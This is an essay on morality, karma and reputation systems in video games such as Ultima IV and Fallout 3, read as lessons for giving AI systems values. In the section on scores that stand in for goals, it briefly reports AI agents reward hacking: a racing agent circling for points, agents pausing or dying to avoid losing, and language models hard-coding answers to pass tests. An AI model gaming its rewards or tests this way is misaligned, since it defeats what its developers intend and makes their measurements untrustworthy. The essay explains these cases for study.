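# Morality and reputation systems in video games, and what they teach about giving AI systems values

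## What are morality and reputation systems, and why compare them with AI?

Many video games contain rules that judge how the player behaves. A well-known example comes early in *Chrono Trigger*, a Japanese role-playing game from 1995. The player controls a boy named Crono at a fair, where a large sack sits unguarded on a table. A girl named Marle bumps into Crono and drops her pendant. About an hour of play later, Crono is arrested for kidnapping Marle, who turns out to be a princess, and witnesses from the fair testify in court. If the player took the sack, its owner complains of a stolen lunch. If the player reached for the pendant before helping Marle up, the prosecutor argues that Crono cared more about her fortune than about her. *Best Bits*, an account of the scene from the game's publisher, Square Enix, points out that games train people to pick up everything they see, and that most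 players don't think about these choices the first time. The delay also discourages players from going back to change their choices, because replaying the fair from an earlier save would mean repeating an hour of play.

The test stayed secret only until players compared notes. Caves of Narshe's *Crono's Trial*, a page on a fan site, explains how to get a verdict of not guilty, and anyone who reads it can behave impeccably at the fair without caring about the people there. Developers of AI systems have a similar difficulty, because they write a score or an instruction that stands in for what they want, and the system may satisfy it without doing what they want. Players have been looking for weaknesses in rules like these since game designers began writing them in the 1980s.

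Crono's accusers are non-player characters (NPCs), which are controlled by the program. The rules that record the theft and bring it up in court are a morality system, the set of rules a game uses to identify actions as good or bad, score them and react to them. *Towards Simulated Morality Systems* (Casas-Roma, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual pattern in role-playing games. Killing an innocent makes a character more evil, other characters then shun or attack the killer, and the story may end differently.

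The score is often karma, a running total of points for good and bad deeds, which the player may or may not be able to see. A morality meter shows the player a morality score, usually on a single line from good to evil. The Western *Red Dead Redemption 2* has a meter for "honour" and marks each change with icons and sound effects. *It's a Terrible Choice to Make but Also a Necessary One* (Wright and Denisova, 2024) uses "morality system" and "morality meter" interchangeably, but a game can keep a score without showing it. *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) traces morality tracking back at least to *Ultima IV* in 1985, though meters became popular only after *Star Wars: Knights of the Old Republic* in 2003.

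A reputation system records how others regard a player or agent and changes how they respond. In the fantasy game *Dragon Age: Origins* (2009), each of the player's companions has an approval score, which the player can look up in a menu and raise with gifts. *Dragon Age: Inquisition* (2014) hides the scores. The player sees a message such as "Solas greatly disapproves", and Solas's conversation changes. The two games differ in legibility, which is how easily the people being judged, or those overseeing them, can see what counts and why.

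### The Dungeons & Dragons grid

Moral alignment, the label that marks a game character as good or evil, came to video games from tabletop games, where it began as a way to sort armies. *Chainmail*, a set of rules for battles with miniature figures, listed fantasy troops as Lawful, Chaotic or neutral so that players could build opposing sides, according to EN World's *Alignment in D&D*. The tabletop role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* (D&D) adopted the labels in 1974, with Law more or less the good side and Chaos the evil one.

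Gary Gygax, the game's co-creator, separated the two ideas two years later. In *The Meaning of Law and Chaos in Dungeons & Dragons*, Gygax (1976) argued that strictly enforced rules can be corrupt and that chaos can be friendly and honest, so a character needs a position on two axes. Crossing the axes gave five alignments, one in each corner and a small neutral area in the middle. *Advanced Dungeons & Dragons* later added four along the sides, making nine. The creatures in brackets are Gygax's examples from 1976.

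| | Lawful | Neutral | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Lawful good (paladins) | Neutral good | Chaotic good (elves) |
| **Neutral** | Lawful neutral | True neutral (elementals) | Chaotic neutral |
| **Evil** | Lawful evil (vampires) | Neutral evil | Chaotic evil (demons) |

Gygax wanted the referee, or Dungeon Master, to track each character's behaviour on the graph. A character starts at the centre of its alignment, and the referee moves it according to what it does in each week of game time. Stronger acts count for more: "unruly" is less chaotic than "lawless", and "unpleasant" less evil than "wicked". A character may act against its alignment, but enough such acts will change the alignment unless "counter-deeds" restore the balance. A paladin, a kind of holy knight, who strays outside a marked area of the graph must seek a divine quest at once or lose paladin status for ever,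 barring divine intervention. A top-level priest who fails to atone drops back to seventh level. The introductory *Basic Set* of 1977 also let the referee take away experience points, which make a character stronger. Grognardia (2009), a blog on the history of the hobby, reproduces the passage, which gives the example of a "good" character who kills or tortures a prisoner.

Gygax's system already had most of a modern morality system, including the dubious rule that good deeds cancel bad ones. The big change with computers was the loss of the referee. Gygax admitted that the adjustments were often subjective and that his placing of creatures on the chart partly reflected his own ethos. But a human referee can notice that a player is giving alms only to restore a paladin's alignment and refuse to count it, while a program will add the points unless it has a rule for that case.

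### Who does the judging?

*Moral calculus in videogames*, an undated essay on game design, distinguishes between keeping a game's moral score in the world itself and keeping it in the heads of its characters. *Knights of the Old Republic* keeps it in the world. The program places the player at an exact point between the light and dark sides of the Force and moves that point as soon as the player does something relevant. It shows the point on a meter and uses it to determine the character's appearance and available powers. Casas-Roma and colleagues call this a "god's eye view", because the player can't hide even a murder from the program, and its judgments are facts within the game.

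When characters judge the player, the rule needs more conditions. "Killing innocent people is evil" becomes something like "a decent person who finds out that you kill innocent people will think badly of you." The player can avoid this disapproval by killing out of sight, reaching the next town before the news does, or finding less decent company. Two characters can also hold opposite opinions of the same player without this being a bug.

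Many games mix morality and reputation systems. *Fable* (2004) keeps one central score, which every villager knows at once. This is an odd picture of society, but the essay suggests reading it as a thought experiment about a world where good and evil were absolute and everyone knew who was which. A shared opinion makes more sense in *Black & White* (2001), where the player is the god of a small population of simple villagers who would probably all reach the same view. *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006) totals the player's fame and infamy centrally, then uses those totals to adjust each NPC's "disposition", a number for how much that NPC likes the player. The trial in *Chrono Trigger* is also a mixture, because it looks like judgement by witnesses but the player cannot take the lunch unseen.

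Even a game that tracks everything a player does can record only the player's actions, such as giving a beggar a coin, and not the reasons for them.

### Scores that stand in for goals

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and is unrelated to alignment in D&D. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik contrast it with machine ethics, a neighbouring field that tries to build moral theories into machines. They say alignment researchers rely more on what people approve of or can agree on.

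A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number for what it does, and changes to get higher numbers. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function. It is one kind of specification, meaning a written rule, score or instruction that stands in for what the designer wants. A request typed to a chatbot and a table of karma points are also specifications.

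Designers use stand-ins because they can seldom measure the thing they care about. Suppose a library wants children to read more and offers a prize to whoever borrows the most books over the summer. At first the count is a decent guide, since children who read a lot also borrow a lot. Then one girl realises that nobody checks whether the books are read, so she starts borrowing forty picture books at a time and returning them unopened the next day. This breaks no rule, raises the library's figures and will win her the prize. Scoring well by the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose is called reward hacking. In games it usually takes the form of farming, where a player repeats an easy scored action to collect points.

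Borrowing was a good measure of reading until the prize gave people a reason to fake it. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

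Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the same idea into symbols. For a situation *x* and a response *y*, let *r\**(*x*, *y*) be how good the response really is by the developers' lights, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) the score that it earns. The gap between them is

Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r\**(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*).

The score is misspecified if it does not rank the responses in the same order as *r\**. Reward hacking occurs when training keeps pushing the system towards responses that raise *r̃* and lower *r\**. Forty unread books have a high *r̃* and an *r\** of about zero. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compression, in which a single number has to represent many qualities. Very different behaviours then get the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. A poor checker may give the same mark to a valid proof and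 a fabricated one. A karma total also compresses different behaviours into one number, since a coin given out of pity adds as much as a coin given for the points.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises a formal definition from 2022 by Skalse and colleagues, under which a score that stands in for a real goal is unhackable only if raising the score's expected value can never lower the expected value of the goal. The library's count fails as soon as a child spends an afternoon carrying books when she could have been reading. The condition is strict, and it is hard to think of a count of good deeds that would meet it.

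Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and uses "specification gaming" for exploiting a flawed task once the model is in use. Wang and colleagues treat the two terms as synonymous or closely related. The wider sense of "reward hacking" is more convenient for games, because a player who farms karma learns the trick and uses it in the same sitting.

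Several of the textbook cases come from games. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) repeats some from a list that DeepMind researchers collected. An agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets instead of continuing the race. Another paused its game indefinitely to avoid losing, and a third killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a similar racing agent alongside language models (AI systems trained on text to produce text) that hard-code answers to pass a programmer's tests.

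### Three comparisons

The most direct comparison, based on the racing agent, is between a player and an AI system in training. A designer creates a score to encourage decent behaviour, and the player pursues the score. Many thousands of people have done this under different rules, and they publish the tricks they find. Their guides and complaints could show which kinds of rule fail first, and whether hiding the score helps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, test language models with a related setup that has a reward for the model to earn and a separate, hidden measure of safety.

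Formosa and colleagues borrow a distinction from the game scholar Miguel Sicart between reactive players, who treat a game as a system to optimise, and reflective players, who respond to the moral content of a choice. Training an AI by reward seems likely to produce a reactive player, but a language model has also learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. If the two kinds of player respond differently to the same morality meter, anyone drawing lessons for AI has to decide which kind a model resembles.

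A second comparison is between NPCs and AI systems. A designer gives a character motives and scruples, then releases it to users who will try everything. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe two ways of giving a machine values, taken from earlier work by Colin Allen and colleagues. In the top-down approach, the designer writes the rules in advance, but rules cannot cover every situation. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from its surroundings, and the designer loses control over what it learns. Commercial games have used both. Every NPC in *Oblivion* has a fixed score for respect for the law, and a hungry NPC with a low score may steal food even though no script calls for a theft. In *Black & White*, the player raises a giant creature and can reward or punish it for actions such as eating a villager. Cases like these could show what happens to values that seemed sensible in the studio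 when characters face situations nobody planned for and players who enjoy provoking them. The characters are far simpler than a language model, which makes it easier to trace a fault to the rule behind it.

The last comparison is between an online world, where many players judge one another, and a population of AI agents that have to decide whom to trust. Casas-Roma and colleagues argue that researchers could treat a role-playing game as an artificial society, with its NPCs as the members and the player as one more participant. They also point out a limitation of *Oblivion* for this purpose, which is that its NPCs can change their opinions of the player but not of each other. In an online world, thousands of human players can change their opinions of one another. They can also trade favours, take revenge, spread false stories or come back under a new name. What happened in those worlds could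 show which ways of pooling opinions still work when people have reasons to lie, and how much policing the company that runs the game still has to do.

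## How did designers turn right and wrong into rules?

*Lords of Karma*, a text adventure that Avalon Hill published in 1980, sends the player's character to Heaven for collecting enough karma points. The player earns points by completing tasks, such as returning a kidnapped princess to her father, and by praying and offering treasure to the gods. The player loses many points for killing a friendly character. A character who dies too early comes back to life on a mountain top, after burning briefly in hell if the total is below zero. Since treasure and good deeds add to the same total, a player with enough treasure can make up for a killing. The program picks the number of points needed at random and never reveals it, so a game may end almost at once or last for hours.

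In *Xanadu*, a Japanese action game that Nihon Falcom released in October 1985, every monster attacks the player, but the program counts some as good and others as bad. Killing too many good ones raises a statistic called Karma, which stops the character from advancing to a higher level at the temples. To fix this, the player has to find a bottle of black poison in a dungeon and use it, which takes away half the character's hit points, the measure of how much injury it can survive. The player sees only a creature attacking, but killing it in self-defence still counts as wrong if someone at Falcom labelled it good.

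### Why Richard Garriott wanted a game about virtue

In *Ultima IV: Quest of the Avatar*, also from 1985, the player's main task is to become an "Avatar of Virtue" by behaving well over many hours of play. There is no villain to defeat. Its designer, Richard Garriott, told Kotaku Australia that the idea came from players' letters. *Ultima III* was the first game he released through his own company, Origin, so it was the first whose fan mail reached him. Players wrote that they killed everyone in the towns, robbed the shops and murdered Lord British, the king who represents Garriott, because this was the fastest way to grow strong enough to beat the real enemy. Garriott realised that the best strategy in all his games so far was to be "un-virtuous". In GameBanshee's *Richard Garriott Interview*, he adds that the supposed villain of a role-playing game usually just waits for the player to arrive,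 while the hero pillages the countryside to prepare for the fight.

The letters may have mattered less than Garriott says. *The Road to IV* (2014), by the game historian Jimmy Maher, points to an interview in the November 1983 issue of *Softline* magazine, in which Garriott was already planning a game about becoming an avatar by acquiring sixteen attributes. Because magazines took a while to print, the interview must have happened within weeks of *Ultima III*'s release, which left little time for many letters to arrive and change his mind. Maher suspects that the idea started with a television documentary that mentioned a belief that Jesus had visited India and was an avatar, a god in human form. Garriott came away with a confused version of Hinduism in which a person becomes an avatar by purifying himself in sixteen ways. Letters from religious campaigners also upset him, and one campaigner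 called him a "Satanic perverter of America's youth".

Garriott's diagnosis of his earlier games seems right. Maher points out that they more or less forced players to steal and kill to win. Players had done what the rules rewarded, and Garriott decided to change the rewards.

### Eight virtues and eight hidden counters

Garriott set out to write a code of ethics that did not rely on religion. He found its structure while watching *The Wizard of Oz*. The Scarecrow wants a brain, the Tin Man a heart and the Lion courage. Garriott turned these into three principles: Truth, Love and Courage. Each principle can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and he assigned a virtue to each.

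| Virtue | Principles | Some acts that raise it | Some acts that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Truth | Paying a blind shopkeeper in full | Underpaying her |
| Compassion | Love | Giving gold to beggars | Attacking harmless creatures |
| Valor | Courage | Fighting evil creatures | Running away from them |
| Justice | Truth and Love | Letting harmless creatures escape | Attacking townspeople, stealing |
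| Sacrifice | Love and Courage | Giving blood to a healer | Refusing to give blood |
| Honor | Truth and Courage | Fighting evil creatures | Taking other people's treasure |
| Spirituality | All three | Meditating | |
| Humility | None | Giving humble answers | |

The scheme is neat, but its last row is awkward. Maher's essay on the finished game, also titled *Ultima IV*, calls it "truly bizarre" to define humility as the absence of truth, love and courage. Garriott later explained that he would have preferred pride there, but pride isn't a virtue, and he needed something to fill the eighth place. He also said that the system was arbitrary and that dozens of others would have worked.

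A new game begins with a fortune teller, who asks seven questions that set one virtue against another. In one, the player has killed a dragon, but a lord mistakenly believes that he killed it himself. The player must choose between honestly claiming the prize and humbly letting the lord keep his belief. The answers determine the player's favoured virtue, profession and starting place. Garriott didn't want players to roll dice for their characters, because they would keep rolling until they got the best numbers. He didn't want them to choose the numbers either, because anyone who knew the equations could work out the perfect choice.

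He tested the questions on Origin's staff of about twenty. They first ranked the virtues by importance, and about a week later they answered the questions. All but two people got the same ranking both times, and those two had only swapped a pair of virtues. This result supports the questions, but it shows only that people's choices in imaginary dilemmas agree with their stated opinions, not how they would act in real ones.

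Once play begins, the program keeps a separate counter for each virtue. According to Ultima Codex's *Karma*, an article on a fan site, every counter starts at 50 or higher, the favoured virtue starts at 65, and the player needs 100 in all eight. One act can move more than one counter. For example, giving a beggar a coin raises both Compassion and Honor. Many acts count every time, while others, such as recovering certain items, count only once. C64-Wiki's *Ultima IV*, a player's guide, notes that giving blood takes away 100 hit points and advises players to have at least 400 first.

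The player never sees these numbers. To check their progress, the player has to visit Hawkwind, a seer in Lord British's castle, who describes progress in each virtue in vague terms. In a modern version of the game, the visit itself can count as a good deed. A developer's reply to a bug report by bliznik, in *ULTIMA4*, lists consulting Hawkwind, meditating and being humble among the acts that change a counter. When a counter is full, the player takes a rune and a mantra to that virtue's shrine and meditates to gain one-eighth of Avatarhood. After all eight, the player still has to recover a book of wisdom from the bottom of a dungeon, which even Garriott considered largely irrelevant.

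Maher traces the idea to the referee's alignment chart in *Dungeons & Dragons*, which Garriott automated and divided into eight virtue scores. With separate scores, a surplus of one virtue can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a player has 100 points in seven virtues and 60 in Honesty. The total is 760 out of a possible 800, which would be a very high score on a single scale. In *Ultima IV*, this player can't become an Avatar without dealing more honestly with shopkeepers. Within each virtue, however, good deeds still cancel bad ones, and a player could fill the Compassion counter by repeatedly giving coins to the same beggar. *Ultima V* (1988) and *Ultima VI* (1990) went back to one general score, starting at 75.

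Players responded to the hidden counters in different ways. The blogger behind CRPG Addict, at 13 or 14, wrote the eight virtues on index cards and drew one each morning to practise that day. A reader of the blog recalls spending almost the whole game as a "self-serving slug" and then making up for it by systematically donating blood.

### The same fight, judged twice

We know the hidden rules in detail because a programmer using the name ergonomy-joe reconstructed readable source code from the PC version's files, according to Ultima Codex's *Ultima 4 Decomplied* (2016). Ultima Codex's *Ultima IV monster data* uses that code to list which creatures the program treats as evil. Orcs are on the list and horses aren't, so fighting an orc has the opposite moral meaning from fighting a horse.

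Suppose a player kills an orc. The program checks the orc's tag, which marks it as evil, and raises Valor. If the player runs away instead, Valor and Sacrifice fall. If the player meets a horse, attacking it lowers Compassion and running away raises Compassion.

| What the player does | Orc (evil) | Horse (non-evil) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Valor and Honor rise | Compassion, Justice and Honor fall |
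| Runs away | Valor and Sacrifice fall | Compassion and Justice rise |
| Lets it run away | No change | Compassion rises |

The player presses the same keys in both columns. Garriott explained the difference to Kotaku Australia by saying that running from a weak but evil creature is cowardly because the creature will go on to prey on some villager, whereas a hungry bear that the player spares will hunt rabbits. This reasonable argument depends on a prediction about what the creature will do next. Garriott made that prediction in advance for each kind of creature and stored his conclusion in the tag, so the program doesn't make one itself.

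Some of the conclusions are hard to defend on those grounds. In Ultima Codex's tables, a giant rat and a slime each have between 24 and 63 hit points, do up to 9 points of damage and are worth 4 experience points, but the slime is evil and the rat isn't. Pythons and giant spiders, which can poison people from a distance, also count as non-evil, so a player who lets a giant spider go gets credit for compassion, even though the spider might attack someone else. A separate rule lets the player run from mixed groups of evil and non-evil creatures without losing Valor.

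Garriott liked to distinguish ethics from morals. In a remark that a reader quotes on CRPG Addict, he says that ethics exist for logical reasons, "while morals exist because somebody says so." By that definition the program contains only morals, because it includes Garriott's tags but not his reasons for them, which the player has to guess.

Richard Garriott, who designed *Ultima IV*, was suspicious of fixed rules himself. Apart from the fortune teller's questions, the game rarely shows its virtues in conflict, and Maher worries that this encourages moral absolutism. *Ultima V* explores the same worry through a tyrant, Lord Blackthorn, who enforces the virtues by law. Under his laws, anyone who fails to give half their income to charity loses all of it, and liars lose their tongues.

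### Fallout 3 and the massacre at Tenpenny Tower

*Fallout 3* (2008), set in the ruins left by a nuclear war, has a single karma score. It runs from −1,000 to 1,000, according to *Moral Decision Making in Fallout* (2009), a largely admiring essay by the political scientist Schulzke. A character is very evil at −750 or below, evil up to −250, neutral up to 249, good from 250 and very good from 750. Stealing lowers the score a little, and killing lowers it more. The largest penalty Schulzke mentions is in the town of Megaton, where a player who sets off an unexploded nuclear bomb for money loses 1,000 points. A player who disarms the bomb and deals with the man behind the plot gains 200.

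On these figures, a player with a perfect score of 1,000 who destroys Megaton ends up at zero, in the middle of the neutral band. The game therefore classes a character who has done a lifetime of good and committed mass murder as morally average. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno, in *Categorizing Morality Systems Through the Lens of Fallout* (2019), identify the general problem that the total doesn't show which deeds produced it. Every character also knows the score at once, as in *Fable*.

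Other games in the series handled this better. The first *Fallout* (1997) gave the title "Childkiller" to players who killed children, and good deeds could not remove it. *Fallout: New Vegas* (2010) kept a karma score but added separate measures of fame and infamy for each town and faction. A player with a lot of both in one town might be labeled a "Soft-Hearted Devil" there but could have a different reputation elsewhere.

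The best-known test of *Fallout 3*'s karma is a task called Tenpenny Tower. A group of rich people live in a fortified apartment block in the desert. A band of ghouls, who are disfigured by radiation but can still think like anyone else, want to move in, and the tenants refuse because they consider ghouls subhuman. The player can kill the ghouls or help them take the tower by force, which kills the tenants. Bosman (2019), in *There Is No Solution!*, describes disliking both options and feeling "rather smart" for finding a third, persuading the tenants to let the ghouls in. The two groups seemed to get along at first, but when Bosman returned two in-game days later, the ghouls had killed all the original tenants.

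The player earns good karma for the peaceful settlement and keeps it after the massacre. According to Fallout Wiki's *Tenpenny Tower*, when the player returns, the ghouls' leader, Roy Phillips, blames a "misunderstanding" and says that the tenants had it coming. Another ghoul advises the player to ignore the smell from the basement, where the bodies are.

A player might reasonably want to stop Phillips before this happens, but a player who kills him loses a significant amount of karma, according to FMod, who found the rule annoying enough to change it. The first version of FMod's modification, offered in *Tenpenny Tower*, reset Phillips's alignment tag to neutral so that killing him would no longer carry a significant penalty. Under the game's rules, changing that one label turned a seriously wrong act into a more or less acceptable one, even though Phillips's plans and the danger to the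 tenants were the same.

### A model of a moral action

Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno, in *From Games to Moral Agents*, use these games to ask how a machine could tell that a situation involves a moral question. They divide the work into three steps: identifying an event as morally relevant, assessing how good or bad it is, and reacting. In their view, research on machine ethics has concentrated on the last two, because researchers usually "spoon-feed" their systems situations they have already marked as moral.

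The omission is serious. Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman at home and sees her nephew put her purse in his bag. A researcher who types in "the nephew is stealing from his aunt; what should the robot do?" has already done most of the work of interpreting the scene. In the actual kitchen, the robot sees a man moving a purse. He may be stealing it or taking his aunt shopping. He also moves a kettle and a chair, and the robot has to work out that the purse is the thing to worry about.

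Games seem to offer a way of studying this, because a player can do thousands of things that nobody scripted and the program has to notice which of them matter. From their examples, Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno extract a model with three main parts:

- the agent, who acts and who has a moral alignment or a record of past deeds;
- the act, with a list of possible consequences and the probability of each;
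- the patient, who receives the consequences and also has an alignment or a record.

They add two things that the games they studied had left out. One is the relationship between agent and patient, since someone deciding whom to save may be related to one of the potential victims. The other is the act's effect on the agent, which distinguishes a starving child who steals food from other thieves. The model only describes what happened, so judging whether it was right or wrong requires a separate set of values.

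At Tenpenny Tower, the agent is the player, the act is persuading the tenants, and the patients are the tenants and the ghouls. The possible consequences include a lasting peace and a massacre. Suppose the player puts the chance of peace at 90% and the chance of a massacre at 10%. Under one set of values, the act might be acceptable because peace is much more likely. Under another, which weighs each outcome's harm by its probability, a 10% chance of a massacre might be too high. The model includes the information needed to apply either set of values, provided that someone can fill in the probabilities.

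Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno say they have not settled what counts as a patient, which might include animals, the environment or even objects. They also acknowledge that neither the games nor the model can connect one event with another, so a player can arrange somebody's death in two innocent-looking steps. They expect connecting events to be even harder in the real world, where an observer lacks a game program's nearly perfect information.

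Games can do more than a list of prepared dilemmas in the first step, identifying moral events, because their rules can cover situations the designer never imagined. In *Ultima IV*, the rule about attacking non-evil creatures applies to any such creature anywhere in the game. But the program recognises the event only because Garriott chose "attack" as a relevant act and tagged the target. If he had left beggars out of the rules, giving to them would have been morally neutral. Like the list of dilemmas, the games rely on people to specify in advance what is morally relevant, though they do so by category instead of by individual case.

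### Three moral theories or one table?

Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno also argue that existing games represent three ethical theories. They read *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* as consequentialist (judging acts by their results), *Fallout 3* as judging intentions, and *Ultima IV* as a form of virtue ethics (concerned with a person's character and habits). If they are right, by 2008 programmers had solved a good part of the problem of putting moral philosophy into code. However, the games' rules support each reading only in part.

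They argue that *Oblivion* must be evaluating results, because killing a peaceful citizen loses moral points and killing a bandit gains them, even though the act is the same. But the tag on the victim describes what sort of person the victim is, and a consequentialist would want to know what happens next, such as whether the bandit would have robbed anyone else or whether the citizen had children to support. "Do not kill innocent people" is a standard example of a moral rule that holds whatever the results, and the program's behaviour fits that rule at least as well. A game has all the data it needs to calculate how an act changes everyone's welfare, but they acknowledge that games don't usually do this.

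The reward for the settlement at Tenpenny Tower is a stronger example of the intention reading. An earlier paper by Casas-Roma and colleagues quotes a definition of *Fallout* karma as measuring "not only the effects of your actions but also your intentions", and the reward appears to fit that definition. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno propose that an outside observer can identify an agent's intention with the most likely consequences of an act, given what the agent believed at the time. By that standard, the player meant well because they expected the settlement to bring peace.

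This has a problem even as a definition. A drunk driver intends to get home safely and probably will, but we still blame people for driving drunk. If we judge people only by the most likely result of their actions, we excuse anyone who takes a small risk of something terrible.

It also assumes that *Fallout 3* has information that the program doesn't have. The karma award doesn't depend on what the player believes. Someone who has read a guide, knows about the massacre and would enjoy it can negotiate the settlement and get the same good karma as Bosman did. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno say the massacre was unforeseeable, but FMod thinks that conversations in the game make Phillips's plans clear. A simpler explanation is that the designers attached points to the settlement and never revised them. They presumably imagined a well-meaning player, so any intention the score reflects is one they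 assumed. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that relying on the agent's beliefs only moves the problem of reading minds elsewhere.

*Ultima IV* has the best claim of the three. Players must do many good acts over a long period, and Aristotle, in Schulzke's summary, thought that people acquire virtues by practice, as they learn a craft. The eight separate counters also allow for someone who is brave but dishonest. But Aristotle held that courage lies between fear and overconfidence, and that finding the right point takes practical wisdom. C64-Wiki's advice for raising Valor is to fight evil creatures as much as possible, which sounds more like overconfidence. The counters also don't record a player's reasons for acting.

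Underneath the three theories, the calculation is much the same. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno acknowledge that in all three games the patient's alignment mainly decides whether an act counts as good or bad. In symbols, if *K* is the player's score, *a* the act and *t* the tag on the person or creature at the receiving end, then

*K*(new) = *K*(old) + *w*(*a*, *t*),

where *w* is a number that the designer has looked up or made up in advance. *Fallout 3* adds *w* to a single total. *Ultima IV* has eight totals, with a separate *w* for each, and requires the player to fill them all. This is a real difference in what players have to do to succeed. It is a smaller difference in how the program understands what they did, since in both cases it consults a table.

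### Who filled in the table?

Schulzke compares *Fallout 3*'s karma to the "hedonistic calculus" of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who wanted to measure pleasure and pain by factors such as intensity, duration and certainty. Bentham's plan has never worked well, partly because nobody knows how to put a number on another person's pain. Schulzke thinks it is more promising in a game, where the developers decide what each character wants and how much it suffers.

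Schulzke describes the developers of *Fallout 3* assigning a number to each act according to how serious they thought it was, instead of measuring the pleasure and suffering it caused. Bentham would have reached a verdict on destroying Megaton by weighing the suffering in the town against the pleasure of the man who wanted a better view. The developers started with the verdict that blowing up a town is very wrong and assigned it −1,000. Because almost everyone shares that opinion, it is easy to overlook that the number expresses the developers' judgment and was not calculated.

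The limits of a karma score are easier to see when the developers can't decide which choice is right. "Free Labor", the main task in an expansion to *Fallout 3*, takes place in a city where slaves live miserably and many people suffer from a degenerative disease. The player can free the slaves and seek a cure by kidnapping a baby, or protect the baby and the scientists working on a more humane cure, which leaves the slaves in bondage. Schulzke admires the dilemma and reports that the designers gave no karma for either choice, "as if to say that there are good reasons for both." But an act with no moral significance, such as choosing a hat, would also score zero, so a program that reads only the score couldn't distinguish it from this dilemma.

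Schulzke anticipates the complaint that such games judge players by their developers' personal values, and considers this a strength. People in real life also have to live with other people's moral judgements, and a murderer's private belief that the killing was justified doesn't prevent a conviction. This is a reasonable defence of karma in a game, since working out which actions the rules count as good can make a player think. The comparison with a court is less convincing. In court, a defendant can present evidence that the victim was planning a massacre. A player who kills Roy Phillips to save the tenants can't make that argument, because the designers decided how the killing would be judged when they chose Phillips's tag.

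## How did players earn high moral scores without behaving well?

Players couldn't contest the moral judgments that designers had built into these games, so they looked for easy ways to get favorable ones. Most of their tricks in single-player games depend on one of five flaws. A game may reward the same good deed repeatedly, let good deeds cancel crimes, keep its best rewards for extreme scores, ignore crimes that nobody sees, or let players undo a choice once they know its result.

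### Water for beggars and gold for herbalists

Three beggars in *Fallout 3* ask the player for purified water, and each bottle given earns good karma. According to The Vault's *Purified water*, a page on a fan wiki, they never stop asking, so the supply of karma is unlimited. PlayStation Universe's *Fallout 3 cheats and hints* lists the trick as "Infinite Good Karma". According to The Vault's *Karma*, the game shows players a status and a title, but never the number behind their karma. Hiding the number didn't prevent this trick, because players only had to know that each bottle raised it.

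Players of *Fallout 3* can earn karma by giving clean water to beggars, but it is fairly rare, and a robot butler in the player's home supplies at most five bottles a week. Donating money is more convenient. Confessor Cromwell, who preaches beside the unexploded bomb in the town of Megaton, gives one karma point for each bottle cap, the local currency. A player who sets off the bomb loses 1,000 points and kills Cromwell along with other townspeople. But UHS's *Fallout 3 Hints* lists a second church, in Rivet City, that also gives karma for cash. If its rate is the same, the player can recover the lost points by donating 1,000 caps, and can put the payment for setting off the bomb towards that donation. Formosa and colleagues repeat an earlier complaint that the game seems to let players "make up for mass murder by piling water bottles on beggars".

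Players can also farm negative karma through repeated petty theft. One house in *Fallout: New Vegas* contains about 157 small books, and stealing any of them lowers karma. If The Vault's unconfirmed figure of 5 points per book is right, stealing them all lowers karma by about 785 points, more than three-quarters of the penalty for blowing up a town in *Fallout 3*.

In *Ultima IV*, players who wanted to steal learned to do it early. Finding the runes and stones that the quest requires raises the virtue counters, so a thief who hasn't found them yet can expect to regain most of the lost points by continuing the quest. Stealing later is riskier, because a player who has already completed a virtue at its shrine can lose that eighth of Avatarhood by misbehaving. The reward for each rune counts only once, which stops players from collecting it repeatedly but not from stealing first and using it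 to make up the lost points.

Cheating and then making amends is especially profitable with the blind herbalists, who trust customers to count out the right money. The player asks for 99 units of a spell ingredient, hands over one gold piece, and repeats this for the other five ingredients, getting 594 units for 6 gold but losing some Honesty and Honor. The player then buys a single unit of the cheapest ingredient, usually ash, and pays the full price, which starts to repair the damage. The trick works because the game counts each purchase as honest or dishonest, regardless of how much the player stole.

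### How many gifts cancel one murder?

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented game. Suppose a gift of water adds 5 points to the player's score and a murder takes away 100. After *n* gifts and *m* murders, a player who started at zero has

*K* = 5*n* − 100*m*.

Setting *K* to zero gives *n* = 20*m*, so twenty gifts cancel one murder. If each gift takes ten seconds, a player can cancel a murder in three minutes and twenty seconds.

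Raising the penalty for murder doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty is 1,000 points, 200 gifts still cancel it, which takes a tedious 33 minutes or so. As long as gifts are unlimited and each one adds points, a player can cancel any finite penalty with enough of them. A maximum score doesn't help much either. If the score can't rise above 100, a player can save up enough points for only one murder in advance, but can still commit ten and make up the points with gifts afterwards.

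### Rewards for extreme scores

In Sucker Punch's *inFamous* (2009), the hero, Cole MacGrath, has electrical powers that depend on his karma. According to the *inFamous* fan wiki's *Karma*, each major power has three good upgrades and three evil ones. The best good upgrades require the rank of Hero, and the best evil ones require the rank of Infamous. Players who drop below a rank lose access to its upgrades. In *I choose you*, a post on a web comic's site, Tim (2009) concluded that once players have picked a side at the beginning, every later choice just means pressing the matching button.

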